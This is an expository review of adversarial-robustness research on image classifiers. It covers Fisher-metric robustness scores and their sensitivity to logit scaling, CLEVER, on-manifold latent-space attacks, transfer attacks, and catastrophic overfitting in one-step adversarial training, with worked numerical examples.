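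The integral also needs enough points. On 40 of the Qwen3 messages, this time comparing all pairs of prompts within a message, the correlation was 0.56 with only the two endpoints, 0.83 with six points and 0.87 with eleven.

The straight path in embedding coordinates is not necessarily a geodesic of the Fisher metric. A geodesic might go around the region where the metric is large, so the length integrated along the straight path is only an upper bound on the geodesic distance. Finding the shortest path would require searching over paths, which Cavanagh and colleagues leave for later work.

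Even without that search, computing the accurate distance takes six passes through the model, each of which also computes a derivative, while a single ordinary pass on the edited prompt gives the exact answer. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no computation and present the result as evidence about the geometry. Only the metric at the original prompt could save computation, since a program could compute that matrix once and score every possible replacement with it, but this version did no better than Euclidean distance on Qwen3. The study measured only the first token of the reply and did not test larger models.

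### Image encoders under random noise

A one-token edit has a fixed size, so the prompt experiment can't show at what distance the local metric begins to fail. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, varied the distance. They worked with image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and measured changes by the Euclidean distance between feature lists instead of Fisher information. With Φ for the encoder, J for its Jacobian and u for a random direction of length 1, they defined

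r(η) = average of ‖Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)‖² / average of ‖ηJu‖².

The ratio is the squared change in the features after a step of length η, divided by the change that the pullback metric at x predicts. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is right on average. Szymkowiak and colleagues used 2,048 directions per image and paired each with its opposite, which cancels the first error term, so the ratio departs from 1 only with the square of η. In a ReLU network, the ratio stays at exactly 1 until the steps leave the linear region around the image.

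In all the trained encoders, the ratio stayed near 1 for small steps, rose above 1 to a peak, and then fell. During the rise, the features move further than the metric at the image predicts, much as the output of the language models did in the middle of the path. The eventual fall is less surprising, because the prediction grows with η² without limit and so eventually exceeds any response that levels off.

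Encoders with random weights had no such peak. The peak was also absent from a network that Szymkowiak and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, although the network memorised 89.5 per cent of them, and from one trained on random noise. So the peak seems to come from learning something real about images, though the experiments do not establish how.

Adversarial training moved the peak 10 to 30 times further out, mainly because it reduced the predicted change about 2,000-fold. The predicted change is a squared distance, so a very small step moves the features about 45 times less. In the ResNet-50 encoders, the peak also became higher as the training budget grew. An adversarially trained encoder is therefore very flat at the image but noticeably less flat farther away, and measuring only the slope at the image would overestimate how much the training helps against larger noise.

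These results are for random directions, but an attacker does not choose directions at random, and a network can be close to linear for random noise yet strongly curved along the path of PGD. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/388, so the average gives almost no information about the few directions that matter most to an attack. The ratio also compares only the sizes of the two changes, so it would still be 1 if the features moved the predicted distance in an entirely different direction. These limitations may explain why the results look so different from Durgule's, where the gradient turned more during attacks on the more robust of two adversarially trained networks.

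### The top eigenvalue as a robustness score

Zhang and colleagues look at the worst direction, proposing the largest eigenvalue λ of the input Fisher metric as a robustness score that can be computed without running an attack. They average either λ (lower is better) or 1/λ (higher is better) over a set of images.

The theory behind the score starts from the upper bound on λ that the earlier three-class example contradicted. With the missing factor of two, which the proof in their appendix includes, it is

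λ ≤ 2 · max pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ‖J‖²,

where J is now the Jacobian of the class scores, or logits, and ‖J‖ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. ‖J‖ is at most the product of the corresponding norms of the layers, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this product for four kinds of network and ranked them. They expected the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to be the most robust, followed by ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

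Ranking the networks by their upper bounds may not give their true order, because a bound may be loose for one network and tight for another. Zhang and colleagues call their ranking a trend. They then measured the four networks on CIFAR-10 after training them against the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), an iterative search for a small Euclidean perturbation.

| Network | Expected place | Mean λ | Mean 1/λ | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) |
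|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.61 | 77 | 39.4 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 0.77 | 125 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3 | 56.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6 | 94.8 |

VGG-16 was expected to rank third but came first on every measure. The mean of 1/λ ranked the networks in the same order as CW, which is the best evidence for the score, although four networks are very few. The mean of λ ranked ViT second, but PGD fooled it more often than any other network. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had trained the networks against a different attack, but a score meant to be independent of attacks should be useful in exactly this case. After the CW training, ResNet-18's mean λ was 66 per cent lower, yet PGD still succeeded on 87 per cent of the images.

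The two averages can lead to opposite conclusions about a dataset. When ResNet-18 was tested on chest X-rays, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the X-rays were the most fragile dataset by mean λ (5.95, against 1.11 and 0.73) but the most robust by mean 1/λ (36, against 1.4 and 5.7). A few images on which the network is uncertain can dominate mean λ, and a few on which it is very confident can dominate mean 1/λ. The mean 1/λ of 97,686 for VGG-16 must come largely from images on which λ was almost zero.

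Zhang and colleagues checked how well the quadratic form predicts the KL divergence at a budget of 8/255. On ResNet-18 the error was 0.0007, less than a thousandth of λ, and they concluded that it was negligible. But the error should be compared with the predicted divergence, ½δᵀGδ, not λ. They do not give the directions of their perturbations, but if these were random and used the full budget, the predicted divergence would itself be only about 0.0004 to 0.003. The check does not cover perturbations that change a confident label, which produce divergences hundreds of times larger.

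Computing the score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 also took about three times as long as running PGD. A faster version needs only the network's outputs and tries random directions, but on the X-rays it gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95, presumably because random directions almost never come close to the worst one. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a diagnostic tool that helps explain why a network is vulnerable, not as a replacement for attacks.

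### Multiplying the logits by ten

A calculation with two classes shows what the score responds to. Suppose the logit of the correct class exceeds the other by 10. This difference is the margin s. Suppose also that s is linear in the input and its gradient has length 10. The decision boundary, where s is zero, is then exactly 1 away. From the two-class formula,

λ = p₁p₂‖∇s‖² ≈ e^(−10) · 10² ≈ 0.0045.

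Now multiply both logits by 10. Every input keeps its label, so the boundary stays where it was and no attack needs a larger or smaller perturbation than before. But the margin and its gradient are now both 100, and

λ ≈ e^(−100) · 100² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

The network is now about 10³⁷ times more robust as measured by λ. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, 1/λ would be too large to store. Dividing the original logits by 10 instead raises λ to about 0.2, again without moving the boundary. The score therefore depends on both the distance to the boundary and the network's confidence, and multiplying the logits by a constant changes the confidence.

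The Fisher length of the straight path to the boundary hardly changes. It is

∫ √(p₁p₂) ds from 0 to s = π/2 − 2 arctan(e^(−s/2)).

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| λ at the image | 0.0045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Fisher length predicted from the image (√λ · 1) | 0.067 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| True Fisher length | 1.557 | 1.571 |

The limit of π/2 is also the Fisher–Rao distance from certainty to a tie between two classes. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the Fisher–Rao distance to explain a classifier's predictions. With the original logits, the metric at the image underestimates the Fisher–Rao length of the path to the boundary by a factor of 23, because the metric grows towards the boundary. Half of this length lies in the last 17 per cent of the path, or in the last 1.8 per cent after the logits are multiplied.

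This also affects the numerical integral. With six evenly spaced points, as in the prompt study, the trapezoid rule gives 1.56 for the original network, which is almost exact, but 5.0 for the rescaled one, more than three times the correct value. The rescaled network's result would be close to zero if the path crossed the boundary midway between two points. Integrating along the path therefore removes the problem in principle, but a very confident network needs a far finer grid.

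The same problem affects the choice of step size. Martino and Tschiatschek move an image in small steps towards a prediction with equal probabilities, and use the Fisher metric to limit the KL divergence of each step. They warn that this limit relies on a local approximation and that the true divergence may exceed it, so their method also limits the Euclidean length of each step. In the example, a KL limit of 0.01 alone would allow a first step of √(2 · 0.01/0.0045) ≈ 2.1. A step of that length towards the boundary would end well past it, with a true divergence of about 10.

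Trained networks can have logits this large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and found that dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. The same happens with text. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled the logits of a film-review classifier to make it extremely confident. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89 per cent, because rescaling doesn't change the predicted class, but its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20 to 59 per cent. The attack selects words using changes in the class probabilities, which now barely moved. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when they recalibrated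 the model.

### Dividing by the gradient

Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient fixes this problem, because rescaling does not change the ratio. It is 10/10 in the original example and 100/100 after the multiplication, and both give the correct distance of 1. CLEVER, an older score, is based on this ratio. It divides the margin by the largest gradient found at random points in a ball around the image, so it also partly accounts for how the gradient changes nearby. Zhang and colleagues include CLEVER in their comparisons, but the value they report under that name is the gradient's length alone, without the margin. Their results therefore do not show how λ compares with a score that rescaling does not affect.

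Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, added the bending of the margin to the score. If γ is the margin, b the length of its gradient at the image and a the largest norm of its Hessian within the ball, no label change is possible within a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

as long as this distance lies inside the ball. In the example, γ and b are both 10, and as a approaches zero the formula gives the distance of 1. With a = 20 it guarantees only 0.62. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the second most likely class was 0.024 without the bending term and 0.026 with it. The CW attack needed an average perturbation of 0.101, so both scores were cautious by about a factor of four.

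The guarantee holds only if a is the largest value in the ball, but a program can only estimate a from samples. Goodfellow (2018) objected to the original score on these grounds in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary fragile network. The output is then constant within small regions and jumps between them, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point and the network gets an extremely high CLEVER robustness score.

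Weng and colleagues replied that an evaluator who knows the network can ignore the rounding when computing gradients. They tried this on an ImageNet network whose input they rounded to three bits per colour. The score for the second most likely class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding did not raise it. This answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the rounding. Goodfellow also argued that numerical saturation inside a network can have the same effect without any warning, and the reply addresses this only in part. CLEVER avoids saturation in the softmax function because it uses the logits, but units deeper in the network can saturate too.

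For an evaluator, the useful part of a local metric is the direction of its top eigenvector. In the two-class example, this eigenvector lies along the gradient of the margin whether or not the logits are multiplied by a constant, so it remains a sensible direction in which to start an attack. The eigenvalue describes how fast the probabilities change at the image, which matters to someone who relies on those probabilities. Neither the eigenvalue nor the Fisher length gives the distance to the boundary, and the Fisher length is close to π/2 for every confident two-class prediction, however near or far the boundary is. To find the distance, the evaluator has to search beyond the image. Before trusting any attack-free score, an evaluator can multiply the logits by ten and recompute it. If the score changes, it is at least partly measuring confidence.

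## Attacks that search a learned model of the data

When data lie on a sphere, an attacker can use a formula to return any point to the data manifold, but nobody has such a formula for photographs. Attackers usually use a generator instead, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The images it can produce form a learned approximation of the data manifold. The attacker searches the latent codes, rather than the pixels, for one whose image the classifier gets wrong.

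### Searching latent codes

The search needs an encoder, which turns the image x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, state the attacker's problem as

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where ζ is the change to the code and η the latent budget. They solve it much as PGD solves the pixel problem, with up to 40 gradient steps. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

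Jᵀg,

where g is the loss gradient at the decoded image and J is the decoder's Jacobian. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of g that points straight off the learned manifold. The attacker also needs no projection afterwards, because dec(z + ζ) lies on the learned manifold however long the step is.

Keeping a perturbation small preserves an image's label in pixel space but not necessarily in latent space, where a short move along the manifold may turn a five into a six. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. In practice, they train a separate generator for each class, so that the generator for fives produces only fives.

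### How the decoder distorts the budget

Changing the code by a small ζ changes the image by about Jζ, where J is the Jacobian of the map from codes to images. A ball of radius η around the code therefore maps approximately to an ellipsoid around the image, with half-axes ησᵢ, where the σᵢ are the singular values of J. These values differ between directions and from one code to the next.

A decoder that turns polar coordinates (r, θ) into points in a plane has singular values 1 and r. A latent budget of η = 0.1 allows a move of 0.1 along the radius everywhere, but it allows a move around the centre of 0.5 at r = 5 and only 0.05 at r = 0.5. The plane is flat, so this unevenness comes entirely from the decoder's coordinates. Two generators that produce the same images can therefore give different results at the same η.

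The decoder also bends the loss. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the code are

JᵀHJ + Σ gᵢ∇²decᵢ,

where H is the Hessian in pixel space and decᵢ is the decoder's i-th output. The second term remains even if the classifier is linear. Suppose the attacker in the plane wants to increase the horizontal coordinate, starting from r = 5 and θ = 30°. FGM in the plane does this perfectly at any budget. A single gradient step of length 1.5 in latent space swings past the horizontal axis and lowers the coordinate from 4.33 to 3.44. Staying on the manifold thus doesn't make a one-step attack reliable, and the decoder can even introduce curvature that the pixel problem did not have.

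An attacker can instead measure the size of the step ζ with the pullback of pixel distance, requiring ζᵀJᵀJζ ≤ ε². The best small step is then proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg, which moves the image along the tangential part of g, as on the sphere. But the attacker must solve a linear system at every step, and the method corrects only for the uneven lengths, so a long step can still overshoot.

### Letters with a known manifold

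Stutz and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, which is hard to establish if the manifold is only estimated. They therefore built a dataset called FONTS, in which a program takes the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. The program is differentiable, so it serves as an exact decoder with six transformation parameters. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained generators instead.

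They then attacked the classifiers in pixel space with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and searched the manifold for the point nearest to each adversarial example. On FONTS this was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST they approximated the manifold by the space spanned by 50 neighbouring images and got the same result.

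The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise would also move an image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. A random step in the space of 784 pixels has on average only 50/784 of its squared length in a given 50-dimensional subspace, so a step starting in that subspace ends about 97 per cent of its length away from it. For a six-dimensional subspace, the figure is 99.6 per cent. The measurements still show that the adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

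Stutz and colleagues also give a reason why the gradient should point off the manifold. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near x, the gradient g must be perpendicular to every tangent direction. Jᵀg is then zero, and a latent attack has no direction to start in. On-manifold attacks succeed because real networks do not meet this condition everywhere.

Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, and on fully connected networks it stayed near 100 per cent regardless of the test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning natural inputs the classifier has not learned to handle.

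Training with on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller with the learned generators on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were worse. Training on adversarially chosen shifts and rotations restored the benefit on both datasets. On-manifold training did not improve robustness to ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training improved that robustness, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of normal training.

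### Off the manifold or on it

Gilmer and colleagues found errors exactly on their spheres and explained the vulnerability by the error rate alone. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, reply that those spheres were undersampled and that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier gets the whole manifold right. A robust classifier has to be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold, and this region has as many dimensions as the pixel space, however few the manifold has. The difference between the two dimensions, called the codimension, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. It is about 3,050 for a CIFAR-10 class if Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of 20 dimensions is right, but only 1 for a sphere in 500 dimensions, which made the spheres a poor place to look for off-manifold errors.

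Codimension explains how much room there is for such errors, but not why a classifier makes them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, is robust if the training images cover the manifold densely enough. Adversarial training within small balls around the images can need far more data for the same guarantee. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies this argument to training by replacing each ball with the region closer to its training image than to any other. It reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

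Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that robustness off the manifold depends on the norm. Between two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the boundary safest against Euclidean perturbations lies 0.15 from each. By their formula, the boundary safest under the ℓ∞ norm comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere. They expect the two norms to conflict in a similar way generally where the data manifold is curved.

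Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer an explanation for the errors themselves in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They trained a network on points of two classes arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The decision boundary first moved close to the whole sheet and then formed shallow dimples, passing just below the points of one class and just above those of the other, rather than cutting through the sheet in vertical walls. The score changed steeply in the vertical direction, which let the network separate neighbouring points without bending the boundary sharply.

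On this account, an attacker crosses the boundary by moving a tiny distance off the manifold, while the nearest real example of the other class is far away along it. Nothing makes a perpendicular perturbation resemble the target class, so it looks like noise. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, and the best attack should then run partly along the manifold and start to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues cite earlier observations of this on robust networks. The chessboard example has a codimension of only 1, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it supports the claim about photographs.

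The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They turned each training image into an adversarial example for another class, relabelled it with that wrong class and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified unaltered test images well. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class in natural images. If they are right, the perturbations are not just noise off the manifold.

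Shamir and colleagues explain the result in terms of height. Suppose the original cats are at height 0, and the first network's boundary runs ε below them and ε above the pictures of guacamole. The attack pushes each cat down by 2ε, and the new label calls it guacamole. If the second network also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary passes ε above the shifted cat, at height −ε, where the first boundary was. The original cats then fall on the cat side. This explanation assumes that the second network leaves that gap. A boundary above the original cats would also fit the shifted images, but the second network would then misclassify every original cat. Shamir and colleagues say their account need not contradict the one based on features.

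In 2026, Zaher and colleagues used a latent search to change pictures of animals until a classifier labelled them as another species. They measured, in the feature space of a robust network, what share of the squared change lay along the tangent space of the generator's images. The share was 0.17 with an ordinary classifier and 0.74 with an adversarially trained one. This agrees with the dimpled model's prediction about adversarial training, but the test is lenient, because the adversarially trained classifier came from the same pretrained network that defined the feature space.

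For ordinary pixel attacks on images, the evidence favours the off-manifold account. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, more training data did not make these attacks less successful, as it should have if they mostly found generalisation errors. On-manifold errors also exist, and more data does reduce them. The number of errors in each group depends partly on the model of the manifold. A generator with ten latent numbers cannot reproduce every irregularity of a pen stroke, so even an unmodified test image may lie slightly off the generator's manifold.

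### Anchoring an attack so that it transfers

Attackers often can't compute the gradients of the network they want to fool, so they attack a substitute, called the surrogate, and hope the result also fools the victim. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) argues that such attacks transfer poorly because they drift off the manifold, where the decision boundaries of different networks disagree.

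The method has two parts. The first is an anchor, an operation P that is meant to pull the perturbed image towards natural images before it enters the surrogate S. The attacker maximises L(S(P(x + δ)), y). The second part chooses the starting point of the attack. An inner problem improves the perturbation from a given start, and an outer problem adjusts the start so that the perturbation also works on three randomly altered copies of the surrogate. The method is "bilevel" because the inner problem is nested in the outer one. After three rounds of this nested optimisation, the attacker runs an ordinary ten-step attack through the anchor.

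Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting images on 12 victim models. Across 16 combinations of existing attacks, the method raised the average success rate from 22.5 to 39.3 per cent. With plain PGD, the rate rose from 22 to 43 per cent on ordinary convolutional victims, but only from 8 to 12 per cent on transformers, whose architecture differs more from the surrogate's.

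The default anchor shrinks the image to 90 per cent of its size and enlarges it again, without using a learned model of the data. The table compares anchors for the attack based on PGD.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 15.2 |
| Optimised start, no anchor | 20.0 |
| With a learned denoiser | 21.3 |
| With a compact diffusion model (OFA-S) | 25.4 |
| With high frequencies removed | 25.9 |
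| With colours rounded to fewer levels | 28.6 |
| With resizing (default) | 28.6 |
| With Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7 |
| With Tiny-SD, a smaller diffusion model | 33.1 |

Two of the image generators did best, which gives some support to the manifold explanation. But rounding the colours, which needs no knowledge of natural images, beat the learned denoiser and the third generator. Much of the gain probably comes from removing fine detail that only the surrogate responds to. Older transfer attacks resize images at random for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues infer the drift from the networks' features and losses and do not measure the distance to a manifold in the main comparisons. The attack also returns x + δ rather than the anchored image, so its output need not lie on any manifold.

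### Geodesics under a robust metric

Zaher and colleagues use a generator for a different purpose, which is to produce counterfactual explanations. These show what would have to change in an image for the classifier to decide differently, for example which parts of a cat's face would have to look more like a dog's. The usual method is to search for an image close to the original that the classifier gives the new label. A targeted adversarial example is defined the same way, so whether the result is an explanation or an attack depends largely on how closeness is defined.

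Suppose an attack must raise the classifier's dog score by 1. An invisible pattern raises the score by 10 per unit of pixel distance, and a visible change to the muzzle raises it by 1 per unit. The pattern therefore needs a distance of only 0.1, compared with 1 for the muzzle, so a search that minimizes pixel distance finds the pattern. Distance could instead be measured by the change in an ordinary classifier's features. If these features respond to both changes just as the score does, each change now has a distance of 1. Turning a cat into a convincing dog also requires changing the ears and fur, which adds distance, so the pattern is still the shorter route. This happens because the features of a non-robust classifier respond to the pattern as they would to a real change.

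Zaher and colleagues build their metric from an adversarially trained network. If h_k is the network's k-th chosen layer, J_k its Jacobian with respect to the image, w_k a weight and J the generator's Jacobian, the metric on latent codes is

G(z) = Jᵀ( Σ w_k J_kᵀJ_k )J.

Perceptual counterfactual geodesics (PCG) starts from a path between the codes of the original image and a real image of the target class. It first shifts the points in between so that the robust features change as evenly and as little as possible along the path, which makes the path approximately a geodesic. It then lets the target endpoint move and adds a classification loss. From time to time, it replaces the endpoint with the nearest point on the path that already has the target label, which shortens the path.

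PCG was compared with four other latent searches on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. R-FID uses a robust network's features to measure how far the resulting images, as a group, are from real images of the target class, and lower is better. The semantic margin is positive if an image lies closer to training images of the target class than to those of the other classes.

| Method | Distance it uses | R-FID | Semantic margin | Label changed (%) |
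|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixels, flat latent space | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98 |
| VSGD | None | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92 |
| RSGD | Pullback of pixel distance | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96 |
| RSGD-C | Pullback of ordinary features | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94 |
| PCG | Pullback of robust features | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95 |

All five methods changed the label almost every time, but only PCG's images usually looked like the new class. REVISE, which penalises pixel distance directly, had the smallest Euclidean pixel distance and the worst R-FID. Both quality measures in the table rely on a robust network, which could favour PCG, but PCG also had the best standard FID, at 8.3 against 12.7 for the next-best method. The size of that margin is less certain because another table in the paper gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same configuration.

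The explanation for PCG's success is less convincing than the results. Zaher and colleagues write that the metric assigns a large length to directions that robust training suppresses. Their formula implies the opposite, because a direction that hardly changes the robust features has almost no length. If the robust network responds to the invisible pattern with only 0.1 per unit, the pattern in the example has a squared length of 0.01, less than under either of the other metrics. The robust metric does register visible changes reliably, which should keep the path from passing through strange images. But the starting point may matter just as much. PCG starts from a real image of the target class and moves back towards the original, while the other methods start from the original and follow the classifier's gradient, which leads straight to the pattern. The comparison changes both the metric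 and the starting point, so it can't separate their effects.

### Errors of the generator

A latent attack can only test images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a certain style of handwriting, the attack will miss every error the classifier makes on it. The attack also misses nearly all ordinary pixel perturbations. Surviving a latent attack is therefore evidence about a classifier's accuracy on unusual natural inputs, but almost none about its robustness to PGD in pixel space.

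The generator may also produce images that don't belong to the data. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples that Stutz and colleagues produced were not very realistic faces. When they used one generator for all classes, the attack often changed the true class of a character, even with the latent budget reduced from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these mislabelled images gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their improved metric cannot repair a badly trained generator, and that they can trust the robust network only near the kind of images it was trained on.

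Encoding and decoding an image usually changes it a little. If the classifier already gets dec(enc(x)) wrong, the latent search did not cause the error, which may come from the reconstruction. An evaluator can find these cases by classifying every reconstruction with ζ = 0 before starting the attack.

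## Adversarial training with one-step attacks and its sudden collapse

Attacks can also be used to train a network. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. This approximately solves the problem that Mądry and colleagues posed, using the attack in place of the worst perturbation within the budget.

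The attack takes up most of the computing time in adversarial training. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, adapted a large image classifier to a new dataset in 2.3 hours with ordinary training and 13.5 hours with seven-step PGD. Training with ten-step PGD takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, while training with FGSM takes two of each. One-step attacks are therefore attractive even if they are somewhat weaker.

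But a network can lower its loss on attacked images either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the attack produces harmless images. The second is easy against FGSM because FGSM relies on a single gradient.

### High accuracy against FGSM, none against PGD

Early in FGSM training, accuracy against both FGSM and PGD usually rises. Then, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM jumps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the network has overfitted to FGSM.

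In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained many networks this way at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 ended with 85.2 per cent accuracy on clean images, 86.0 per cent under FGSM and 0.06 per cent under ten-step PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a similar network scored 36.6 per cent on clean images and 88.2 per cent under FGSM, so the attack more than doubled its accuracy. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that the network can learn to use.

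Contrary to what Teymourian and colleagues write, the collapse harmed clean accuracy in some of their networks, though not in those trained on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images for detecting colorectal cancer, clean accuracy was 37 per cent after FGSM training and 88 per cent after ordinary training.

They also attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with steps of different sizes. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a network trained on ten-step PGD. Both networks were trained at 8/255.

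| Attack budget | Collapsed, FGSM | Collapsed, PGD | PGD-trained, FGSM | PGD-trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

The PGD-trained network loses accuracy steadily as the budget grows. The collapsed network does much worse against a step of 3/255 than against one of 5/255, although an attacker with the larger budget could take the smaller step. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to handle perturbations of certain lengths along the gradient but fails at others. Even a step backwards along the gradient, which should make an image easier to classify, sharply reduced accuracy at 6/255 but not at 2/255.

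A tester who ran only FGSM at 5/255 would judge the collapsed network far more robust than the PGD-trained one. This is gradient masking, but it is easy to get around, since PGD uses the same network's gradients and succeeds almost every time.

### An overshoot in one dimension

Suppose that the loss changes along the FGSM direction by

t − 20t²,

where t is the distance from the original image. The slope at the start is 1, so the linear model predicts that a step of 0.06 will raise the loss by 0.06. In fact the loss peaks at t = 0.025, where it has risen by 0.0125, and returns to its starting value at t = 0.05. The full step ends at 0.06 − 0.072 = −0.012, below the starting loss. PGD with steps of 0.01 climbs to the neighbourhood of the peak and stays there, because the slope changes sign on the other side.

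A step overshoots in this way when the curvature times the step length, λε, is more than twice the starting slope, ‖g‖. Here λε is 40 × 0.06 = 2.4. The ratio of λε to ‖g‖ also determines whether FGM is reliable.

The small hump in this example is harmless, but FGSM training does nothing to keep it small. If the curve is multiplied by 200, the loss starts at 0.1 and the step is 0.05, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 at the original image, 0.07 at t = 0.025 and 0.90 again at the end of the step. Because the loss at the endpoint is low, training on it barely changes the weights, and any attack that stops halfway succeeds.

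Once the surface bends like this, each further update can bend it more, because training keeps supplying images that are no harder than the originals and the network fits them even better. However, the quadratic describes the loss only for short steps. It predicts that images keep getting easier to classify as the step grows, but the collapsed CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell again beyond 5/255.

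### Random starts and gradient alignment

Tramèr and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018) that one-step training leads to a "degenerate" minimum, where sharp curvature near the training images makes the linear approximation inaccurate and the network learns to make the attack's perturbations weak. Such networks remained vulnerable to adversarial examples made on other networks, and to FGSM preceded by a small random step. They proposed training partly on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot change.

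In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training with a simpler change. They added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, took an FGSM step of 10/255 from there, and clipped the total change to 8/255. According to Zhao and Bagchi, this can make a network over seven percentage points more robust than plain FGSM training does.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), disputed the explanation for why the noise helps. They pointed out that adding noise and then clipping makes the average perturbation smaller. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change in a pixel value is 7.1/255 instead of 8/255, so the perturbation's Euclidean length is 11 per cent smaller. A slightly shorter step delays the overshoot but does not remove its cause, and random starts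 do fail at larger budgets.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way at both places. It can improve robustness by more than ten points over plain FGSM training, but it needs extra gradient computations. In a benchmark from 2026, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training.

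Later work corrected both accounts. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, doubles the noise and omits the clipping. The root-mean-square change to a pixel value is then about 12.2/255, roughly 1.5 times that under FGSM, yet N-FGSM is more stable than the method of Wong and colleagues. Shorter perturbations therefore can't fully explain why noise helps. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that varying the perturbations matters more, because a network can't adapt to one particular length if the length keeps changing.

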